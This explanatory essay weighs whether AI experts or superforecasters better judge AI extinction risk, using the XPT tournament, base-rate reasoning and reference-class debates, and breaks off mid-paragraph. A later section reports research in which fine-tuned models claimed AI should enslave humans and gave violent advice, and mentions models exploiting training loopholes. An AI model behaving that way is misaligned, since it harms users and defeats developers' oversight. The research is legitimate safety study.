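# Does AI's novelty favor domain experts, generalist forecasters or neither on extinction risk?

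## Who disagrees about AI extinction risk, and why does novelty matter?

AI extinction risk is the probability that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans by a stated date. It can't be measured directly, so the public debate relies on people's estimates, which differ a great deal depending on who gives them. The clearest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%, according to the Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. For an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

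The choice between these numbers has practical consequences. When the economist Matt Clancy studied whether the returns to scientific research are worth its dangers, his results depended heavily on whose forecasts he used, Luisa Rodriguez recalled in a podcast interview with Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director (*#200*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Normally one would compare how well each group has done on similar questions, but there are few such questions for AI extinction, perhaps none, and people disagree about what follows from that.

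### The two groups

A domain expert has professional knowledge of a subject. For the XPT, the Institute looked for people in academic labs, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change, and it asked its professional contacts to forward the invitation. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which were experts and in which fields. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. The sample was also unusual. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, so the experts' 3% estimate doesn't represent the view of the average machine-learning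 researcher.

A generalist forecaster predicts events across many subjects without specializing in them, and superforecasters are the generalists with the best records. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, for which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of online volunteers to answer questions from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project put the top 2% of its volunteers on teams together each year. Typical questions concerned a foreign election, the price of gold or the chance of protests in some country, and the answers were known within a year or two. The superforecasters' record is therefore real but limited to short-term questions about familiar kinds of events.

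Not all generalist forecasters give low estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with strong results in recent contests, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.38% estimate for extinction, but it suggests that the disagreement is not simply between alarmed specialists and calm forecasters.

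### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, in a post written with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while the Institute's summary of its AI results lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams's count is more likely to be correct, since a commenter under that summary counts 88 superforecasters.

Every participant forecast the main threats to humanity for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. In the first of four stages, participants forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and revised again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing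 about five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash.

Paying for accuracy was harder because a small payment in 2100 wouldn't motivate forecasters today. For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the Institute set money aside and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting their honest probabilities. For the distant questions, it used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group whose answers they cannot see. If that group consists of able people trying to get the answer right, the best way to predict their median should be to work out the right answer oneself.

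Some evidence supports the method. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested it on questions with checkable answers and found that forecasters using it were as accurate as those paid according to the actual outcome. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. However, the method can reward forecasters for coordinating on a wrong answer. If three forecasters win a prize only when they all match, and each expects the others to write zero, each does best by writing zero, whatever the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* proposes recruiting people with strong records and making sure everyone knows that at least one of them will make a real effort. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the results very promising but leaves open whether they would hold outside that study's set-up.

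The headline figures of 3% and 0.38% are participants' own beliefs about the long-run risks, not results of reciprocal scoring. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants gave these beliefs without any payment for accuracy, and separately predicted, for money, what superforecasters and experts would say. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the people who were best at the paid predictions also gave lower estimates of risk from every source. This supports the lower numbers only weakly, because superforecasters share an online forum and have worked together for years, so they may predict one another well without knowing anything more about AI.

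Dropout also shaped the sample, with 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters leaving, according to figures another commenter drew from the report. Karger thinks this makes it harder to measure how far people changed their minds but has little effect on the final medians. The sample may also have missed people on both sides of the debate. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them, and three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

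### What they forecast

In the tournament's estimates for 2100, the size of the gap varies by threat. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that subject. Only about ten of the participants were nuclear specialists. A fall in the human population to below 5,000 counted as extinction.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
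|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | about 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', but the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. For AI catastrophe, the ratio was smaller and the difference was nearly ten points. Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on how the estimates are used. If someone multiplies the probability of extinction by the size of the loss, the two estimates give results that differ by a factor of eight. Someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% would need to act if they accepted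 the experts' estimate, but not if they accepted the superforecasters'. Both groups still ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction among those the Institute asked about.

The gap reflected disagreement about how much AI would change the world as well as how much harm it would do. The groups gave fairly close dates for the arrival of an advanced AI system, which the Institute defined by a list of capabilities. The experts expected it in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. Karger concluded that they mostly agreed about progress and disagreed about whether it would be dangerous. Their other answers only partly support this. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put only a 13% chance on AI that could fully replace human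 labor, or change the economy as profoundly, by 2070. When the Institute told them to assume such AI, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk, though it stayed below the experts' 3%.

In their written arguments, people with high estimates expected fast progress, doubted that developers would manage to align AI systems with human values, and thought companies and governments would deploy them anyway. People with low estimates expected progress to slow, or regulation and collective action to keep risky systems out of use. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Participants who feared AI more also tended to fear nuclear weapons and engineered diseases more. They may have seen real links between the threats, since AI could help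 someone make a pathogen. Another possible explanation is that some people think the world is fragile and others think it is robust, and that knowledge of AI affects their estimates less than the label "AI expert" implies.

A survey of the public is another reason not to rely on the exact values. The Institute recruited several hundred people online, and their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the experts and the superforecasters. The Institute then showed the same people the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. Their median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. Some of them were just picking the lowest number available. Experts with settled views and superforecasters with long practice in probability should change their answers less, but as of 2024 nobody had run the same test on them.

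Participants last revised these forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the medians are not a reliable guide to what either group believes in late 2026. The Institute has since begun the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts.

### Outside view, inside view and novelty

Forecasters distinguish between the inside view, a forecast from a model of how the particular case works, and the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. Suppose a family wants to know how long it will take to add a room to its house. The builder takes the inside view and adds up the stages: three weeks for the foundations, five for the walls and roof, and four for wiring and plaster, or twelve in all. A neighbor takes the outside view and finds that, of the last twenty extensions in the town, fifteen took more than twenty weeks. Those twenty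 extensions are the reference class, the set of past cases the neighbor chose to count. The base rate is the share of them that took more than twenty weeks, 75%.

The neighbor's method accounts for delays that nobody puts in the schedule, such as a wet month or a lost delivery, because the record of past jobs already includes them. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the reference class, and the base rate changes if they count only this builder's jobs or only houses on clay soil.

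Now suppose the family wants a house printed by a machine nobody has used. The neighbor has no similar jobs to count, or must start from ordinary houses and guess how much difference the machine makes. The builder can still work through the steps to an estimate, but has never seen such a job finish late, so nothing has corrected the model behind it. Novelty here means a lack of past cases similar enough to provide a usable base rate or train anyone's judgment, and extinction from AI is closer to the printed house than to the extension.

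The tournament's results are weak evidence that the missing record matters. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answer on extinction from natural causes, where geology and astronomy provide millions of years of data. They disagreed about AI and nuclear war, where there are no past extinctions to count and at most a few decades of experience. Karger took the agreement on natural causes as a sign that experts do not just inflate every small probability. But the two groups may have agreed because the Institute did not recruit specialists in asteroids or volcanoes, who might have disagreed with the superforecasters too.

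AI's novelty may favor domain experts, because understanding how the technology works is the best guide left when past frequencies can't help. It may favor generalist forecasters, because their habit of weighing evidence coolly carries over to new subjects, and experts have no comparable forecasting record. Or it may favor neither, because the lack of past cases deprives forecasters of base rates and experts of the feedback that makes experience trustworthy.

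Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a version of each argument. He said that superforecasters have the track record, but that people at the frontier may deserve more trust if AI is changing too fast for outsiders to follow. He added that both groups may be wrong in either direction, so the truth need not lie between their medians. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

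Waiting will not settle whether experts or superforecasters are better judges of AI extinction risk. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100, both groups will look right, since the experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%. Someone who started with even odds between those two figures would, after seeing humanity survive, favor the superforecasters' figure by only 50.7% to 49.3%. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback", which if anything understates the problem. The tournament's short-run questions have not provided a substitute so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that accuracy on the first 38 questions scored had no clear relation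 to beliefs about long-run risk. The case for any of the three answers therefore has to rest on indirect evidence: research on when experts' judgment is reliable, tests of how well forecasting skill carries over between subjects, and AI forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

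## Can base rates say anything about an event that has never happened?

Human extinction has never happened, so a simple count of past cases gives a base rate of zero. That doesn't make its probability zero, just as a driver who has never crashed can still crash tomorrow. Forecasters have a standard formula that turns any number of harmless cases into a probability above zero. It works as well for AI as for anything else, but the forecaster must first decide which cases to count.

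### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), asked how sure anyone could be that the sun would rise tomorrow, going only by the record. He counted 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds at 1,826,214 to one. In its general form, his rule of succession gives the chance that an event occurs in the next case as

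(s+1)/(n+2)

where s is the number of past occurrences and n is the number of past cases.

In the derivation, the forecaster assumes that the event has the same unknown chance, p, in every case. Before looking at the record, the forecaster treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If p is the true chance, the probability of n harmless cases in a row is (1−p)^n. This is tiny when p is large, so a long harmless run makes high values of p much less likely. The forecast is the average of p, with each value weighted by its updated probability. That average is the integral of p(1−p)^n from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of (1−p)^n over the same range, which equals 1/(n+2). The forecaster gets the same result by adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event occurred and one in which it didn't.

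With no extinctions on record, the formula gives a probability of 8.3% after 10 past cases, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Applied in reverse, it converts the AI experts' median of 3% in the XPT to about 31 harmless precedents, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 261. Participants didn't arrive at their numbers this way, but the illustration shows how their disagreement can be read as one about how many harmless past cases are comparable to AI.

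### How much the starting assumption matters

Treating every value of p as equally likely is a choice. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule follows from assuming near-ignorance about p but doesn't justify that assumption. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. In effect it adds half an imaginary occurrence and half an imaginary non-occurrence instead of one of each, so the formula becomes (s+0.5)/(n+1).

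Arbital also argues that Laplace should have treated "the sun always rises" and "the sun never rises" as especially likely from the start. The same idea applies to extinction. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 50% chance that nothing in the chosen class can cause extinction, and spreads the other 50% evenly over every per-case probability of extinction from 0 to 1. After n harmless cases, the chance that the class can cause extinction is 1/(n+2). If it can, the chance that the next case does is also 1/(n+2). The forecast of extinction in the next case is the product of the two, 1/(n+2)².

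| | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | Half the weight on zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast after 10 harmless cases | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Forecast after 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Forecast after 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.0001% |
| Harmless cases that give 3% | 31 | 16 | 4 |
| Harmless cases that give 0.38% | 261 | 131 | 14 |

More data normally makes these choices unimportant. If an event has occurred 13 times in 100 cases, Laplace's rule gives 13.7% and the Jeffreys prior gives 13.4%. But if it has never occurred, Laplace's estimate stays about twice the Jeffreys estimate however long the record grows, because the numerator comes entirely from the starting assumption. A long harmless record can therefore show that the probability is small, but not whether it is 0.1% or 0.05%.

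Base rates are also hard to apply to time because a stretch of history, unlike a house extension, has no natural unit to count as one case. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the usual shortcut, which is that an event that hasn't happened in N years has a 1/(N+2) chance of happening next year, and notes that one could just as well count in seconds. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada treats the decade as a single case and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Byron applies the rule year by year and gets 11/21, or 52%. They have the same data but started from different assumptions without noticing. Before seeing any record, Ada gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance and Byron gave it 1/11.

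Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on units by dividing time into ever smaller intervals. After T years without the event, the chance that it occurs in the next t years is then t/(T+t). Both seismologists therefore get 50%, whatever unit they use.

But the forecaster still has to choose a year to start counting from. There are 74 years left until 2100. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, which gives a 0.025% chance of extinction by then. AI research began in 1956, and 70 years without extinction gives 51%. The four years since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 give 95%. All three calculations use the same observation, that humans have not gone extinct as of December 2026.

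The 95% figure is not credible. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula does badly when the record is short and there is other reason to expect a long wait, because the imaginary occurrence then counts for far more than the real data. They recommend building such knowledge into the starting assumption. For AI, though, experts and superforecasters disagree partly about how long a wait to expect.

Laplace didn't think a count should override an understanding of causes. He wrote that anyone who knows why the sun rises should be incomparably more confident that it will rise again than the odds he had just calculated would justify. He also wrote that if a gambler uses a different coin for every throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future." People who think AI has no precedent are in effect claiming that past events are like throws of a different coin.

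### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a particular 60-year-old woman will live to 80. She smokes, runs marathons and had parents who died young. The insurer could look up how often people reach 80 among 60-year-old women, smokers, marathon runners or people whose parents died young. She belongs to all four groups, but their frequencies differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and many have treated it as a fatal objection to the view that a probability is simply a frequency.

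Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability also face the reference class problem. One account defines probability by dividing the possibilities into equally likely cases, but somebody has to choose the division. Another treats it as a physical tendency of a set-up, such as a coin and the hand that tosses it, but the tendency depends on which features count as part of the set-up. Some accounts treat probability as personal opinion and require only that a person's opinions be consistent with one another. These avoid the problem but give nobody any reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%. If they also require opinions to match known frequencies, they need a reference class again.

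Hájek argues that a woman who smokes and runs marathons has no unconditional probability of survival, only one probability given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons. Both can be correct without contradiction. He concedes that this leaves open which one she should use to plan her retirement. Applied to AI, his view allows one probability of extinction given that AI is a new technology and quite another given that it is a more capable rival, but a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety still needs a single number.

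A common piece of advice is to use the narrowest reference class that has good statistics. An insurer might use 60-year-old women who smoke. For AI, the narrowest class is AI itself, which has no completed cases, and any broader class includes things less like AI. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) finds that purely statistical tools can shrink the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its forecasts came true on average and adjust its classes, but human extinction can happen only once, so forecasters can't do the same for it.

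The problem is less severe for natural plagues, which have killed large numbers of people and left survivors to write about them. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the XPT, takes a base rate of about 25% per century from that history, or 20% between the time of writing and 2100. Another definition gives a lower figure. Sevilla and Erdil mention three recorded pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's people, the earliest in the second century. Their formula for an event that has occurred s times since a first recorded case, 1−(1+t/T)^−s, gives about an 11% chance of another by 2100. So two forecasters who define a plague differently can still give estimates within a factor of two of each other.

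### Rival classes for AI

Forecasters disagree much more about AI. The table applies Laplace's rule to five reference classes that someone might choose. The counts of technologies and prophecies are only plausible figures, and the other counts are rounded.

| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries since our species appeared | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
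| Predictions that the world was about to end | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Mammal species living alongside humans since 1500 | 6,000 | 90 | 1.5% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as writing, steam power and electricity | 24 | 0 | 3.8% |
| Other kinds of human alive in the last 200,000 years | 5 | 5 | 86% |

The highest figure is more than 2,000 times the lowest, while the experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of eight. Choosing between Laplace and Jeffreys changes the estimate very little compared with that 2,000-fold range.

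Someone who counts centuries treats human resilience as the important fact. People have survived ice ages, volcanic eruptions, plagues and world wars, and they now live on every continent. Past centuries are a good reference class for natural dangers, because an asteroid is about as likely to strike in this century as in any other. Both groups in the XPT agreed on a 0.004% risk of extinction from natural causes. Under the formula t/(T+t), that corresponds to roughly two million years without extinction, which is about how long there have been humans of any kind. But none of the 3,000 centuries counted contained machines that could outthink people, so surviving them is poor evidence about a century that may contain such machines.

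Societies have adapted to earlier general-purpose technologies. Steam engines exploded and electric wiring killed people, and then engineers, insurers and lawmakers made both much safer. If AI is a tool of this kind, people will probably correct its faults as they appear. The comparison is weakest where AI safety researchers worry most, because a steam engine has no aims and can't hide a fault from its inspector. The choice of which technologies to include in the reference class is also arbitrary. If the forecaster counts 5,000 significant inventions instead of 24 broad technologies, the probability falls from 3.8% to 0.02%. If the forecaster counts only technologies powerful enough to threaten civilization, there may be just two, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and the probability rises to 25%.

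Failed prophecies are evidence about the people who make predictions, and only indirectly about AI. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, often with great confidence, which is a good reason to discount the next such prediction. A LessWrong forum contributor known as taw dismissed the singularity, the idea that AI will abruptly transform the world, by grouping it with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. By taw's count, none of these beliefs had come true. Other users replied that farming and industry did bring new worlds, and that one could equally count predictions that the future would resemble the past, which also have a very poor record. This category also mixes predictions based on scripture with predictions based on physical mechanisms, and false religious prophecies are weak evidence about whether a particular machine is safe.

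A forecaster who thinks the difference in ability between humans and AI matters most could look at encounters between species. Neanderthals and several other kinds of human lived at the same time as our ancestors and are now extinct, although researchers still debate how much our ancestors had to do with it. Most mammals have fared better, and rats have thrived in human cities. The forecaster has to decide whether humans would be more like Neanderthals, who needed the same land and food as their rivals, or more like rats. Humans may also have an advantage that Neanderthals lacked, because they can design AI systems, test them before release and choose what to teach them. But an AI system wouldn't need breathable air or edible plants, so it would have less reason than humans had to leave other species' habitats intact.

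### Survivorship

The absence of past human extinctions is a flawed guide to the risk, because if any past century or technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a forecast. Forecasters will always find that humanity has survived, whether it has been safe or very lucky.

This is a problem for Laplace's rule, which lowers the weight on high values of p because a harmless run would be unlikely if p were high. For someone who takes their own existence as given, a harmless run is certain whatever the value of p. High values then lose no weight, and the forecast stays at the starting average of 50% even after 3,000 centuries. Sevilla and Erdil apply the same principle to pandemic forecasting. If a forecaster starts the observation period at the first recorded pandemic, that pandemic is certain to be in the record, so it carries no information and the forecaster shouldn't count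 it.

Few people accept the 50%. In a well-known argument against it, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, survival may be good evidence that the danger was low, even though only survivors can consider it. Philosophers disagree about when this reasoning is sound, and so about how far to discount humanity's record of survival.

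Forecasters can partly avoid the dispute by using records that don't depend on human survival. Craters on the Moon show how often large asteroids have passed through this part of the solar system, and fossils show how often other species die out. Disasters that killed a tenth of humanity, the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe, would have left plenty of witnesses, so the record is more trustworthy for an AI catastrophe than for extinction. These methods help most with old dangers. Correcting the record of past centuries makes little difference for AI if those centuries are the wrong reference class.

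### The argument over the outside view

Long before the XPT, two writers had debated whether AI has a usable reference class. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) that almost everything written about the singularity imagined in detail how events might unfold. He argued that people are biased toward such stories and forget how quickly errors build up in a long chain of reasoning. He proposed looking instead at the few occasions when growth suddenly sped up: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, of humans 2 million years ago, of farming 10,000 years ago and of industry 200 years ago. He inferred from their timing and growth rates that another jump was perhaps overdue, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month.

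Hanson also used this class to judge the danger. Each jump seemed to have given its pioneers a smaller advantage than the one before, partly because information and trade spread the gains. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected the next jump to produce only moderate inequality, not an AI in a basement that takes over the world. A reader's comment under the post pointed out two weaknesses in this comparison. Workers displaced by industry found other jobs, but AI could take most of the economy out of human control. Rivals could also copy a plow or a loom by looking at it, which they can't do with an AI system if its developer keeps the code on a private server.

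Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, replied by returning to the experiments that had earned the outside view its reputation. In one, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while the others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days before the deadline and handed them in one day before. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they correctly answered that it was one day before the deadline. That answer would have been a better forecast than the one based on their plans.

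Yudkowsky accepted these results but denied that they applied to AI. He argued that past essays help predict a student's next one because it differs from them no more than they differ from one another. The growth jumps, by contrast, are few, and each is very unlike the others and unlike AI. He called the resulting dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with a different one. Taw had proposed apocalyptic prophecy, and Hanson had proposed farming and industry. If he had to choose a class, Yudkowsky would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, two changes so large that anyone who expected things to continue roughly as before would have been hopelessly wrong. He added that, whatever happened, people could say afterwards that the class that matched the outcome had been the right one all along.

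Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant to end the discussion and had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He saw the two views as ends of a scale. He wanted forecasts to use concepts that had proved reliable elsewhere, so he said people who reason from "intelligence" and "self-improvement" should show how well those ideas had worked for others. Yudkowsky preferred to set the labels aside, list the events offered as evidence and ask how much they reveal about AI. He thought the inference from the invention of agriculture to self-improving AI looked weak on that test.

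Yudkowsky is right that the experiments on shopping and essays don't show that a forecast based on four scattered events over 600 million years can outperform a careful argument. This weakens Hanson's forecast, but it doesn't make Yudkowsky's own forecast more reliable. His reference class has only two members, and his alternative, reasoning from causes, has no record of success on questions like this one.

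The phrase "outside view" later spread beyond reference classes. By 2021, users of the same forums were applying it to extrapolated trends, surveys of experts, averages of several methods and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. Critics proposed dropping the phrase because it lent hunches the authority of experiments that had tested something else, and they wanted people to name the method they had actually used. Others thought a ban excessive. In their experience, speakers usually made clear which trend or survey they meant, and it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". The ambiguity matters for the XPT because a superforecaster who gives extinction from AI a low probability on the grounds that nothing like it has ever happened may have counted past cases, or may just find the idea strange.

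*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) revived Yudkowsky's complaint once AI models could draft academic papers. It argues that historical base rates for how much one person can achieve no longer hold. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether to raise or lower a forecast of extinction, because a tool that lets one person do the work of ten could help someone build a weapon or help someone else defend against it.

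Yudkowsky's barrel suggests testing any proposed reference class by asking whether AI differs from its members more than they differ from one another. For the 24 technologies, the result depends on which features one compares. Writing, steam power and electricity have so little in common that AI might fit among them. But if the relevant feature is the ability to act without a human operator, AI differs from all of them. To apply the test, a forecaster has to judge which differences make extinction more likely, and that requires a theory of how AI might cause harm. The forecaster is therefore relying on the inside view before calculating any base rate.

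Forecasters can therefore calculate a base rate for AI extinction despite its novelty, but they can't check whether they chose the right reference class. With house extensions, the neighbor can make forecasts from the whole town's jobs and from one builder's, then see over the next few years which were more accurate. For AI extinction, switching the class from past centuries to extinct human species raises the base rate from 0.03% to 86%, and no past case shows which is closer to the truth.

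## Why might an unprecedented technology favor domain experts?

If choosing a reference class for AI already takes a theory of how AI could cause harm, the people with the best theory seem to have an advantage. The case for trusting specialists builds on this idea in five steps:

1. Superforecasters owe much of their accuracy to base rates.
2. AI extinction has no good base rate.
3. Without one, forecasters have to work from an understanding of how AI could cause extinction and what could prevent it.
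4. AI specialists have more of this understanding than generalists do.
5. So specialists deserve more trust on AI extinction than they do on geopolitics.

The conclusion is only that superforecasters deserve less deference on this question than on one about an election. Someone who normally follows them could accept every step of the argument and still lean toward their 0.38% estimate.

### Who makes the argument

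In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and skeptics to find out why they disagreed, a format called adversarial collaboration. It asked both sides for the best arguments. Worried participants said that base rates are hard to use for a transformative technology. One reasoned that base rates help little if AI makes the economy grow by 15% a year. Another thought competing reference classes should make people doubt any very confident starting point. The skeptics listed the same difficulty among their opponents' best arguments, so they knew about it but were not persuaded.

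A reader who commented on the Institute's XPT results argued that most people start with a workable model of geopolitics because they grow up hearing about wars and elections. Few non-specialists had such a model of AI before 2023, the reader said, and the news still rarely covered technical safety research. The reader added that geopolitical questions have fairly clear reference classes, which experts and non-experts can both use, while forecasts about AI concern systems nobody has built yet.

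Other forum users have debated how far this argument applies. One pointed out that chess players would obviously beat superforecasters at predicting the best chess move, but was unsure where long-term AI forecasts belong on a scale from geopolitics to chess. Another thought that specialists also need base rates but are better at choosing them, because they can see that AI is more like a new species than an ordinary technology. Karger stated the argument conditionally in his remark about people at the frontier, and he didn't endorse it.

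### What specialists know

Some of the relevant knowledge concerns trends. Developers have found that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as they use more computation to train it. The relation is roughly a power law:

error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers measure. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation lowers the error by about 11%. One worried participant in the 2023 collaboration estimated that more efficient methods and higher spending were each adding a factor of ten every two years, which together would lower the error by about 21%. Someone who knows this can expect the next model to be better without counting past technologies, and a specialist may also have evidence about what could end the trend, such as a shortage of training data. But the formula predicts only the average error, not when a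 model will be able to design a pathogen.

Specialists also know how training shapes behavior. Developers train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, rather than writing its behavior line by line. A specialist knows that a model can do well in training by pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, or by exploiting loopholes in how they score it. Many accounts of how AI could cause human extinction depend on such failures. Someone who imagines an ordinary computer program might instead expect a dangerous goal to be visible in the code, where an engineer could delete it.

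Domain experts' knowledge helps them interpret warning signs. When a model gives an alarming answer, the cause might be the wording of the question, a general breakdown into nonsense or a lasting change in the model's behavior. These causes have different implications for future systems, and experts can design experiments to tell them apart.

### An example from safety research

A finding first released in February 2025 shows how this works. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also changed in ways unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans,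 and others gave violent or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models they had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. They inferred that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. A newspaper reader might instead conclude that the original model had turned evil, or that bad data naturally produces a bad model, but these comparisons count against the second explanation.

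Later researchers looked for the mechanism inside the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and acts like a character the model can adopt. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never had the bad training made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

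This is causal knowledge in a strict sense, since removing the suspected cause prevents the effect and adding it produces the effect. But it came too late to be a forecast. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the original result. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, one of the discoverers credits a good deal of luck, because the discovery took several steps, any of which could easily not have happened. A single survey about a result that surprised its discoverers is not a fair sample of experts' foresight. Still, forecasting extinction requires foresight, and here the specialists explained the result much better than they predicted it.

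Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is more fragile than earlier work suggested. A handful of good examples at first seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of the apparent improvement came from a difference in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad effect as unresolved, and cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

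These disputes support the claim that specialists know more, because a generalist who had read only the early papers would probably have missed the problem with answer lengths. They also show that the specialists' own knowledge is unsettled, even about an effect they can reproduce in a laboratory.

### How much of forecasting skill is base rates?

Researchers have tested the argument's opening claim, which is about superforecasters, using data from the tournaments that made superforecasters well known. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied the explanations people wrote for their forecasts. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range in the summer of 2019, one forecaster speculated about how its leader behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last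 such launch had been in 2017. Only the second used a comparison class, the researchers' term for a reference class.

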